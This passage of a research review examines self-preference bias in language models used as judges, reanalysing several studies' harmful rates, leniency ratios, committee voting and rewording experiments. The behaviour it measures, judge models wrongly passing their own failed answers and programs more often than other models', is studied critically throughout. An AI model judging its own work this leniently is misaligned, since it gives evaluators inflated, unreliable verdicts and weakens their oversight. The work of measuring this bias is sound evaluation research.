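On code, the distilled 32B model probably failed many more of the tasks that GPT-4o got right than the original model did. Its harmful rate against GPT-4o was 1.6%, which requires at least 61 pairs, while the original model's rates of 28.0% and 8.0% fit 7 and 2 pairs out of 25. If some of the extra failures were obvious, the judge could have rejected them easily, and the harmful rate would have fallen even if the judge had reasoned no better. We therefore can't credit the drop from 30.1% to 5.4% to longer reasoning alone.

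Chen and colleagues did control what the judge saw, by removing the long reasoning from the distilled models' answers and keeping only the final response with its brief explanation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) suggests that this was wise. In that study, seeing the generator's reasoning misled judges about as much when they judged their own answers as when they judged another model's.

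### Fewer errors or more ties?

Comparing one-token verdicts with those given after a short chain of reasoning is cleaner, but it also has a problem because ties don't count towards the harmful rate. A judge that declares more ties will have a lower rate even if it doesn't pick the right answer more often. Chen and colleagues report judges' accuracy only for one-token verdicts, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from ties.

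The paper's tables also hint that the one-token rates did not allow ties. For Qwen2.5-14B against Gemma-2-2B on mathematics, one table gives a harmful rate of 100%. Another shows that whenever this judge preferred its own answer in a mixed pair, that answer was correct, which would make the harmful rate zero. Both figures can be correct only if they were calculated under different rules, for example if the first forces a choice and the second allows ties. If written verdicts could end in ties and one-token verdicts could not, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

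### The recheck against proxy answers

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-chain condition with the same five original models and added their control, which replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The table shows the excess self-preference in percentage points, first for one-token verdicts and then with reasoning. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
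|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0* → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3* → 9.7* | 9.0* → 4.1* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9* | 10.3* → −4.8 | 6.6* → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4* | 12.9* → 10.3* | 6.9* → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4* → 8.3* | 17.1* → 10.3* | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The excess falls in 11 of the 15 cases and rises in the other four. The two large rises are on mathematics, for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the benefit is inconsistent. On MMLU, the excess falls for all five judges, and the rise in self-preference that they describe appears only in the harmful rate, which rises for four of the five.

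The excess shrank mainly because the judges became more willing to vote for wrong answers, especially other models', which is not an improvement. Averaged over the five judges on MMLU, votes for other models' wrong answers rose from 44% to 58%, while votes for the judges' own wrong answers rose from 56% to 60%.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B shows the reverse. Reasoning reduced its rate of votes for other models' wrong answers from 40% to 28%, but for its own wrong answers only from 50% to 47%.

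These before-and-after comparisons are rough. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, there are 66 examples without reasoning and 765 with it, so the two figures may not cover the same comparisons. The two studies also report different starting rates. On code, both give Qwen2.5-32B a harmful rate of 30.1% with reasoning, but for one-token verdicts Chen and colleagues give 50.2% and Roytburg and colleagues give 15.3%. Reasoning therefore appears to lower the harmful rate in the first study and raise it in the second. Ties may again be the reason, because any probability that the judge puts on a tie lowers Roytburg and colleagues' figure.

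### Solving the problem again

Reasoning might increase the excess on mathematics because a judge that writes out its working can solve a competition problem afresh, as the toy judge from the previous section does, and so repeat its earlier mistake. If the proxies make different mistakes, the toy judge would need to repeat its own errors only 38% of the time to produce the 19 points that Qwen2.5-7B shows.

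Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how often reasoning leads a model back to the same wrong answer. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly and then solve them again with full reasoning. Of the questions it first got wrong, it repeated its wrong answer on 26% in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and on 62% in MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. An 80-billion-parameter model did no better overall, at 32% and 59%. In the toy judge, repeat rates from 26% to 62% would give an excess of 13 to 31 points.

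They also sampled 20 reasoned answers per question from several models. When the majority answer was wrong, the wrong answers tended to cluster on one option, more strongly in larger models and in reasoning models. A model that reasons better may therefore make fewer errors but repeat them more consistently across samples.

In another experiment, Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B choose between two of its own anonymized answers, presented in balanced order, one from partway through its reasoning and one from the end. The model chose the later answer in more than 95% of cases. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that one 7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. Both answers were the model's own, so a preference for itself over other models can't explain this. Shen and Yao attribute it to a preference for the product of longer reasoning, but a judge that solved the question again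 and reached the same final answer would behave in much the same way.

### More reasoning effort

Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned when judging responses to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

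| Judge | Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Low | 90% | 1.71 (0.73–2.78) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 91% | 1.48 (0.46–2.55) |
| GPT-5 | High | 92% | 1.60 (0.57–2.82) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Default | 84% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low | 92% | 1.56 (1.15–2.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medium | 92% | 1.55 (1.12–2.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High | 92% | 1.63 (1.14–2.25) |

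GPT-5 shows no trend, and its intervals are too wide to rule out either a strong bias towards itself or a bias against itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy and the ratio both jump from the default setting to low effort, then barely change. Pombal and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort does not reduce self-preference and may increase it.

A ratio can rise while a judge becomes less lenient towards itself. Here is a hypothetical judge whose results would fit all three studies.

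| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts its own wrong answers | 60% | 30% |
| Accepts other models' wrong answers | 40% | 15% |
| Difference | 20 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The harmful rate halves, the excess falls a little and the ratio goes up. The judge has become better at spotting errors in general, but it has improved proportionally less on its own errors. The harmful rate in the first row is the relevant figure for reducing wrong verdicts, while the excess is the relevant one for ranking the judge against its competitors, because it measures the judge's unfair advantage.

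The choice of measure does not account for the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its ratio started at about 1, meaning there was almost no difference, so a ratio of 1.6 implies that a difference appeared. However, the intervals for the default and high settings overlap, and the result comes from one model on one benchmark.

### Tests of newer reasoning models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on open-ended tasks, using pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored nearly equally. Its measure is the share of pairs in which a judge chooses its own answer whichever order the two answers appear in, minus the corresponding share for answers by other models. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.124 and the ordinary version scored 0.090. Each score has a standard error of about 0.022, so the gap could easily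 be due to chance.

Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored about −0.10, which may reflect their sensitivity to answer order more than a bias against their own work. These judges rarely chose the same answer in both orders. The share of other models' answers they chose in both orders was about 0.11, whereas it would be near 0.5 for a judge unaffected by order, so −0.10 was almost the lowest score they could get.

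*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives a more practical reason not to rely on a model's own reasoning. Across its experiments, strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from having models of other families check them. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Shen and Yao also improved accuracy by using other models. When Qwen3-4B's answer changed partway through its reasoning, they had three different models solve the question without seeing its answers, which raised accuracy from 59% to 66% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

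A cleaner test of reasoning as a remedy would keep the judge and the pairs fixed, vary only the amount of reasoning, and include proxy answers that make the same mistake as the judge. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) used a similar design to study cognitive biases other than self-preference. It gave models from four families identical prompts with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, and recorded how many tokens they used. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned longer.

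## Checklists that a program can verify

Most of the experiments so far pair a judge's own answer with a competing one. In the main design of Pombal and colleagues, the judge instead sees one response and one yes-or-no item from a checklist, and a program supplies the correct verdict.

Some of the items come from IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain 834 instructions. One instruction is to use no commas, and the checking program searches the response for commas and returns true or false. Other instructions have settings. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained with this checker, gives the example of a bulleted list with a required number of points. The program receives the instruction's name and the number, and returns a separate verdict for each instruction. The judge has to reach the same verdict by reading the response. If a 300-word reply contains a single comma, the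 correct verdict is "false", but a judge that overlooks the comma will pass the reply.

The harder items come from *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of programming contest problems with hidden tests that a correct program must pass. In one problem, quoted in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), the program receives a list of whole numbers and a number x, and must find the smallest difference between two elements at least x places apart. If a test used the list 10, 1, 2, 7 with x = 2, the correct output would be 3, the difference between 10 and 7. A program that compared only elements exactly two places apart would print 6 and fail.

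Pombal and colleagues turned each hidden test into a checklist item, so the judge had to decide whether a program passes that test. They used problems dated after 4 January 2025 to reduce the chance that models had been trained on them, and dropped any test that at least one model failed to judge. This left 177 problems with 5,685 tests, about 32 per problem.

Twelve models served as both generators and judges: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models, three sizes of Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

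### The leniency ratio

The basic quantity is the overestimation rate. For a judge J and a generator G,

O(J, G) = (items G failed that J marks as passed) / (items G failed).

To allow for judges that are lenient to everyone, Pombal and colleagues divide a judge's rate for its own work by its average rate for unrelated models, meaning those outside its own family:

leniency ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G.

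A judge that wrongly passes 60% of everyone's failures has a ratio of 1, and so does one that wrongly passes 6% of everyone's.

Very lenient judges can't have a ratio much above 1, however, because the overestimation rate can't exceed 100%. The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the rate for unrelated models. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could be at most 1.04. It passed 141 of its own 143 failures, which gave it a ratio of 1.03.

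The proxy-answer control of Roytburg and colleagues also tests whether a judge would have been as generous to another model, but it subtracts where the leniency ratio divides. It also compares wrong answers to the same question, while the leniency ratio compares everything the judge failed with everything other models failed, and these may be quite different items. The ratio therefore corrects for a judge that is lenient to everyone, but doesn't rule out that the judge's own failures are harder to spot.

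Neither measure counts the opposite error, failing correct work. For some judges, this leaves out many errors. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed only about 8% of unrelated models' failures, yet only 65% of its verdicts were right, so nearly all of its errors must have been correct results that it marked as failures. If it made this error less often on its own programs, the ratio would not reflect that.

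### Results on the two benchmarks

Accuracy here is the share of all verdicts that match the program's. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | IFEval accuracy | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench accuracy | LiveCodeBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.89 | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 0.46 | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.74 | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.89 | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 0.77 | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
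| Llama 4 Scout | 0.84 | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 0.77 | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 0.79 | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 0.67 | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.88 | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 0.79 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.89 | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.65 | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.91 | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 0.91 | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
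| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 0.97 | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 0.92 | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 0.95 | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B are clearly significant. Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 reflects a difference of about two verdicts. It wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures, and would have passed about 5 at the rate it applied to unrelated models.

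On IFEval, the generators followed about 90% of the instructions, so a judge that always answered "passed" would be about 90% accurate. Only GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B were more accurate than that. Most judges missed most failures, which left little room for them to favor their own outputs.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used the same checker to look for self-preference in editing. Models wrote drafts that broke an IFEval instruction. For each draft, the researchers generated small edits and kept one that the checker confirmed would fix a broken instruction without breaking another. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation, while a model from another family decided in a new conversation. Over 85 drafts by four models, the writers rejected 15.3% of these valid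 edits and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no sign that the writers favored their own drafts.

The comparison is imprecise because the outsider was a different model, and some outsiders were much stricter than others. The outsiders' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they saw, while the writers' rates stayed between 14% and 18%. Guey and Bougault also note that they tested only mid-tier models and can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Still, their result and the IFEval ratios both suggest that any self-preference on simple, checkable instructions is modest in most models.

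On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, eight of the twelve ratios are significantly above 1, and those of the two OpenAI models are far above the rest. GPT-5, the most accurate judge in the study, appears to be the most biased by a wide margin.

### Where the twenty-fold figure comes from

The counts behind the ratios show how much depends on the denominator.

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' | Difference (points) | Ratio |
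|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 532 of 1,849 (28.8%) | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 396 of 1,042 (38.0%) | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,629 of 2,095 (77.8%) | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 pass their own failures equally often. Their ratios differ by a factor of twelve because GPT-5 almost never passes other models' failures.

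When the denominator is this small, a slight change in it greatly alters the ratio. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed 3.8% of unrelated models' failures, about two more in every hundred, its ratio would have been 10. The ratio also depends on how the rates are averaged. Pombal and colleagues average the rates of the ten unrelated models, which gives 1.9%. Pooling all the verdicts gives 252 wrong passes out of 17,722, or 1.4%, and a ratio of 27. In an extreme case from their appendix, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a ratio of 92.5 on the programs that are easiest to judge, with an interval from 30 to 6,939.

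GPT-5 also has the largest difference in percentage points, so the small denominator does not fully explain its ratio. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-largest difference, ahead of GPT-oss-120B, although its ratio is only 1.34.

Maverick's leniency would also distort a benchmark more than GPT-5's. If Maverick had treated its own failures as it treated those of unrelated models, it would have wrongly passed about 416 fewer tests, or 7.3% of the 5,685. The reduction for GPT-5 would have been only 122 tests, or 2.1%, because it had few failures to be lenient about. A difference of two percentage points can decide a ranking at the top of a leaderboard, but it is much smaller than a reader might expect from "20 times more likely".

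The interval around 20.15 is almost certainly too narrow. Pombal and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling individual verdicts, as if each were independent. But a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one will tend to pass it on every test, so 30 wrong passes may reflect a single error. At 32 tests per problem, 337 failures are equivalent to failing every test on ten or eleven problems. If they came from 20 programs of equal weight, and GPT-5 passed or failed each program as a whole, the uncertainty in its own rate alone would widen the interval to roughly 9 to 31. Resampling whole problems would give a better interval. The ratio would very probably stay well above 1, but the data can't reliably distinguish 10 from 20.

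### Failures that a strong coder overlooks

GPT-5 passed about 94% of the tests. A model that codes this well makes few careless mistakes, so a larger share of its failures probably come from misreading the problem, missing a special case or choosing a method that is too slow. It is liable to make the same error again when it judges the code.

If GPT-5 had misread the problem about elements "at least x places apart" as "exactly x places apart", it could trace its program on the list 10, 1, 2, 7 and see that it returns 6 instead of the expected 3. But the problem allows lists of up to 100,000 numbers, which no judge will trace by hand. GPT-5 would have to decide whether the method is right in general, and its own method would seem right because it fits the misreading. A rival's program with an ordinary bug would still look wrong to it.

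A program can fail a test even when its method is correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a program for this same problem that failed only because it used a software library that the grader lacked, while a slower solution passed. A model that writes code as if the library were available will probably judge code the same way, and this will count in the leniency ratio as favouring its own work.

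Pombal and colleagues tested whether strong models' failures are harder to judge. For each program, they averaged the accuracy of all twelve judges on its tests. Programs with an average below 0.7 accounted for 65% of GPT-5's failed tests and 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. Across the twelve generators, failures tended to be harder to judge when the generator had a higher pass rate (a rank correlation of −0.71 between pass rate and average accuracy, p = 0.010).

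They then recalculated the ratio within groups of programs of similar difficulty. The table covers four of the groups, from harder to easier, for five judges.

| Judge | All programs | Average accuracy 0.5 to 0.6 | Average accuracy 0.6 to 0.7 | Average accuracy 0.7 to 0.8 | Average accuracy 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
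| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 2.25 | 1.61 |

GPT-5's ratio falls but stays high wherever it wrongly passed any of its own work. The Gemma models' ratios rise, because their failures tend to be easy to spot, which had hidden some of their leniency towards themselves. The overall ratio therefore exaggerates the bias of strong coders and understates that of weak ones, and the contrast between GPT-5 and the other models is partly due to the measure.

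This control uses how hard a program is for the average judge to assess, and several of the twelve judged code poorly. A program built on GPT-5's own misreading may be very hard for GPT-5 to assess but no harder than other programs for the average judge.

Comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both failed, gives a closer match. This is the study's closest equivalent to the proxy-answer control.

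| GPT-5's leniency to itself, relative to | Number of tests both failed | Ratio on those tests | Ratio on all failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 221 | 7.14 (3.92–23.52) | 5.49 (4.03–8.09) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 | 5.45 (3.07–12.80) | 6.23 (4.68–8.62) |
| Qwen3-235B | 247 | 12.33 (6.45–39.00) | 19.05 (12.68–34.20) |

The ratio is between 5 and 7 when the comparison includes only the two best of these coders. Much of the original ratio of 20 therefore came from including weak coders, whose failures GPT-5 almost always caught. The remaining ratio is still substantial, and the difficulty of the test cannot explain it, because the test is the same for both programs.

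Two programs can fail one test for different reasons, though. Suppose that the toy judge used earlier, which ignores authorship, passes a faulty program only if the program embodies the mistake the judge is now making. As before, r is the probability that it repeats its original mistake, and a is the share of the other model's failures that embody the same one. It then passes r of its own failures and a · r of the other model's, so

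leniency ratio = r / (a · r) = 1/a.

The ratio doesn't depend on how often the judge repeats itself, because that rate cancels out. It depends only on *a*, the share of the other model's failures that have the same mistake as the judge's. If *a* is one in six, the ratio is 6, and if it is one in twenty, the ratio is 20. Ratios of 5 to 12 on shared tests would require *a* to be between about 8% and 20%, which is plausible for programs. Models share mistakes much more often on multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer can take only a few forms.

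GPT-oss-120B's results also suggest that authorship does not explain the leniency. Pombal and colleagues report a ratio of 8.95 for its leniency towards its family. Their definition of family excludes the judge itself, and GPT-5 is GPT-oss-120B's only relative in the study. The ratio would then mean that GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of the tests GPT-5 failed, compared with 20% of those it failed itself and 3% of those unrelated models failed.

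The true figure may be higher. GPT-5's family ratio of 11.91 is exactly the average of its ratio for itself (20.15) and its implied ratio for GPT-oss-120B (20.15/5.49 = 3.67), so the published family figures seem to include the judge itself. If so, GPT-oss-120B passed about 40% of GPT-5's failures, roughly as many as GPT-5 did. Favouritism within a family could contribute, but it would have to be stronger than the judge's favouritism towards itself. It seems more likely that GPT-5's failures are convincing, or that two models from one developer misread problems in similar ways.

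### Checklists, scores and pairwise comparison

Pombal and colleagues also compared four ways of judging the same IFEval responses. The judge was shown one checklist item at a time, was shown all the items at once, gave a single score for the fraction of items satisfied, or chose between two responses with the checklist in view. They ran the last three formats only on the nine models with public weights, leaving out GPT-5 and the two Claude models because of cost.

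To put the formats on one scale, they converted all verdicts into wins, losses and ties between pairs of generators. A judge overestimates a generator if it gives that generator a win or a tie when, according to the checker, the generator's response satisfies fewer instructions than the other's. The leniency ratio is then defined as before.

Pairwise comparison produced significantly more self-preference than the other formats, while checklists and single scores produced about the same amount. Showing the judge one checklist item at a time produced slightly more self-preference than showing all the items together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge recognises its own response more easily when it sees another model's response beside it, and that a narrow question makes it easier for the judge to explain away a failure.

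Some of the apparent advantage of checklists may come from judges overlooking errors in everyone's work. Unlike the harmful rate of Chen and colleagues, this measure counts ties as errors in the generator's favour. When judges saw one item at a time, between 88% and 98% of the overestimates of their own responses were ties. A judge that misses most failures will mark both responses as perfect and produce a tie, whoever wrote them. This raises the rate for unrelated models as well, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

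Counting whole responses instead of single instructions also changes which judges stand out. When judges check one item at a time, GPT-5's ratio on IFEval becomes significant at 1.66 (1.10–2.35). The ratios for Gemma 3 27B (1.10) and Llama 4 Maverick (1.20) are also significant, while Qwen3-235B, the clearest case for single instructions, is borderline at 1.17 (1.00–1.34).

### Committees of judges

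A common remedy is to replace the single judge with a committee. Pombal and colleagues formed one from the largest judge of each family and took the majority verdict on each item. The committee was at least as accurate on IFEval as its members. The table gives each member's own leniency ratio, followed by the committee's ratio for that member's work. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Member | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
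|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 → 1.08 | 1.03 → 0.41* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.34 → 0.48* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 → 1.19 | 0.83 → 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 → 1.10 | 20.15 → 4.18* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.78 → 1.29* |

Pombal and colleagues describe the four significant falls on LiveCodeBench as reductions in self-preference. This is reasonable for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemma 3 27B moved from 1.03 to 0.41, much further from the neutral value of 1. The committee passed Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models, presumably because Gemma's were easy to spot.

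The same reasoning applies to GPT-5. A majority needs three votes, so the committee could accept GPT-5's failures only if at least two judges from other developers voted for them. It still accepted them about four times as often as unrelated models' failures. Judges from other developers evidently mistook GPT-5's failures for successes too, so 4.18 is a rough indication of how convincing those failures were. A committee can therefore leave a strong model with an advantage even when none of its members is biased.

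Voting helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues measured agreement between the five judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On items that every generator had failed, any "passed" verdict is a mistake, so judges who agree on which ones to pass are making the same mistakes. Alpha on these items was 0.31 for IFEval and 0.15 for LiveCodeBench. The IFEval figure comes from only five instructions, each with twelve responses.

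To find out what makes a good committee, the study ran a regression over all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges. The regression does not support Pombal and colleagues' conclusion that including accurate judges is the main driver of the reduction. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the committee's vote. The coefficient for accuracy is also positive, which means that committees of more accurate judges contain members with higher ratios, as one would expect with GPT-5 among them.

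### Dropping the items judges disagree on

Pombal and colleagues also tried removing checklist items on which the twelve judges often disagreed. On IFEval, this lowered the average leniency ratio. This filtering needs no answer key, so a developer could apply it to any checklist.

However, judges can agree on the remaining verdicts and still be wrong. If all the judges gave identical verdicts, none could treat its own work differently from how the others treated it, so self-preference in that sense would be impossible, but they could still all miss the same comma. The items that cause disagreement also tend to be the difficult ones, and a benchmark without them may no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

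## What the judge responds to: wording, labels or shared mistakes

An answer key can show that a judge chose the wrong response, but not why. The judge may favour a familiar style, favour responses labelled as its own, or make the same mistake as the response it chose. Rewording the responses could weaken a preference for style, and removing author labels could prevent a preference based on them, but neither would stop a judge from repeating its own mistake. Several studies try to separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

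### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the wording of answers. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 4,200 words and four options per question. Models answered its 2,086 validation questions by choosing an option and giving a short reason. Feng, in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, gives an example question about how a ship in a science-fiction story found its way through an alien cosmos. One answer is that the crew calculated the route, with a character's astrogation as evidence. Another is that they sighted alien stars. The answer key shows which option is right, even though each model writes its reason in its own style.

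The judge saw the passage, the question and two models' answers. Mahbub and Feng kept only mixed pairs, showed each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. Their five main judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's win rate was 73% by its own verdicts and 66% by the answer key. The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy also fell the most when their own answer was wrong.

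To disguise the judge's answer, Mahbub and Feng had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. They left the rival's answer unchanged. All five judges then chose their own wrong answers less often, and so did four additional judges. For those four, the table gives the harmful rate before and after the edit, and how often each judge correctly identified which of the two answers it had written, both in per cent.

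| Judge | Harmful rate | Recognised its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2 → 66.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.7 → 68.6 | 76.2 → 72.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2 → 67.8 | 67.0 → 65.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4 → 36.1 | 46.2 → 42.8 |

Mahbub and Feng conclude that judges favour their own wrong answers partly because they recognise them. In about 6,700 cases where the judge's answer was wrong, judges tended to vote for the answer they identified as their own (correlation 0.63). But a judge that can't recognise its own writing could also produce this correlation, by picking the answer it agrees with both when voting and when identifying its own answer.

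The table fits the recognition account poorly. Mistral-Small recognised its own answers far less often than chance, yet it had the highest rate of harmful self-preference. The edit lowered that rate by almost 7 points but barely changed how often the model recognised its own answers.

A test on code has the same problem. Mahbub and Feng took wrong MBPP+ programs written by two Llama models and had Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrite them in a different style without changing their output. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own wrong programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55% after the rewriting, but it recognised its own program about 14% of the time both before and after. These percentages come from only about 22 pairs. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy did not change against three of the six rivals.

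Familiarity, the explanation that Wataoka and colleagues proposed, could account for the synonym result. Almost any change of words makes a model's own text less predictable to it, so a judge that favors predictable text would score its own answer lower after the edit, even without recognizing the answer as its own. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because methods for detecting machine-written text exploit this drop in predictability.

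Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the edit, with five annotators per answer, and showed no preference for either version, so a drop in quality probably doesn't explain the judges' reaction to the edits. Judges also reacted more strongly when the edited answer was their own than when they judged the same pairs as a third party. Whether the judge wrote the answer therefore matters, but we would expect this if the text were merely familiar to the judge as well as if the judge recognized it as its own.

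Discarding inconsistent verdicts can also lower the harmful rate when the judge chooses no more correct answers than before. Suppose a judge's own answer is wrong in 100 pairs. The judge chooses its own answer in both orders 60 times, chooses the rival's in both orders 30 times, and is inconsistent 10 times. Its harmful rate is 60/90, or 67%. If the edit makes ten of the 60 verdicts inconsistent and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 50/80, or 63%. This fall is about as large as most of those in the table.

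The edits can also weaken justified preferences. Over all mixed pairs, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, whose own answer is correct in about two-thirds of its mixed pairs. If the edit had made it choose its own answer 9 points less often, whether that answer was right or wrong, its accuracy would have changed by 0.34 × 9 − 0.66 × 9, or about −2.9 points. The drop is therefore consistent with the synonyms making DeepSeek-V3 favour its own answers less in general, without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

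### Rewriting the rival's answer

Harmful self-preference rose when Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's correct answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording. If style were the main cause, it should have fallen even further. Judges also became better at picking out their own answer. Mahbub and Feng explain this by "shared belief", meaning that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, as the toy judge in the earlier sections does.

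The result is also evidence that familiar wording doesn't fully explain self-preference. If it did, having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer should have made that answer more predictable to the judge, and so more attractive.

However, one experiment put synonyms into the judge's own wrong answer, while the other replaced the rival's right answer with the judge's paraphrase of it. The edited answer lost votes in both cases, which would also happen if editing tended to make answers worse. The annotators' comparison makes this unlikely for the synonyms, but a full paraphrase is a much bigger change, and a judge may do a poor job of restating an answer it disagrees with. Having an outside model paraphrase both answers would be more informative.

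Mahbub and Feng then tested whether a judge favors its own writing or its original answer when the two conflict. They had the judge write a reason for the rival's correct answer, and the rival write one for the judge's wrong answer. The three stronger judges chose the correct answer more often than before, while the two weaker ones became less accurate. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that strong models prefer their own writing even when it argues against their original answer.

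The quality of the reasons could explain both parts of this result. A strong model usually writes better reasons than a weaker rival, so a strong judge may have chosen its own on merit. The weak judges tended to prefer their rivals' reasons, which mostly came from stronger models. Showing the same swapped pairs to an outside judge that wrote none of the reasons would help to settle this.

### The QuALITY results with proxy answers

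If a judge votes for the answer it agrees with, it should do so no matter who wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues ran their proxy-answer control on three of the QuALITY judges. The table gives the two rates in per cent and the excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Excess | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 | 2,259 |
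| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 | 2,146 |

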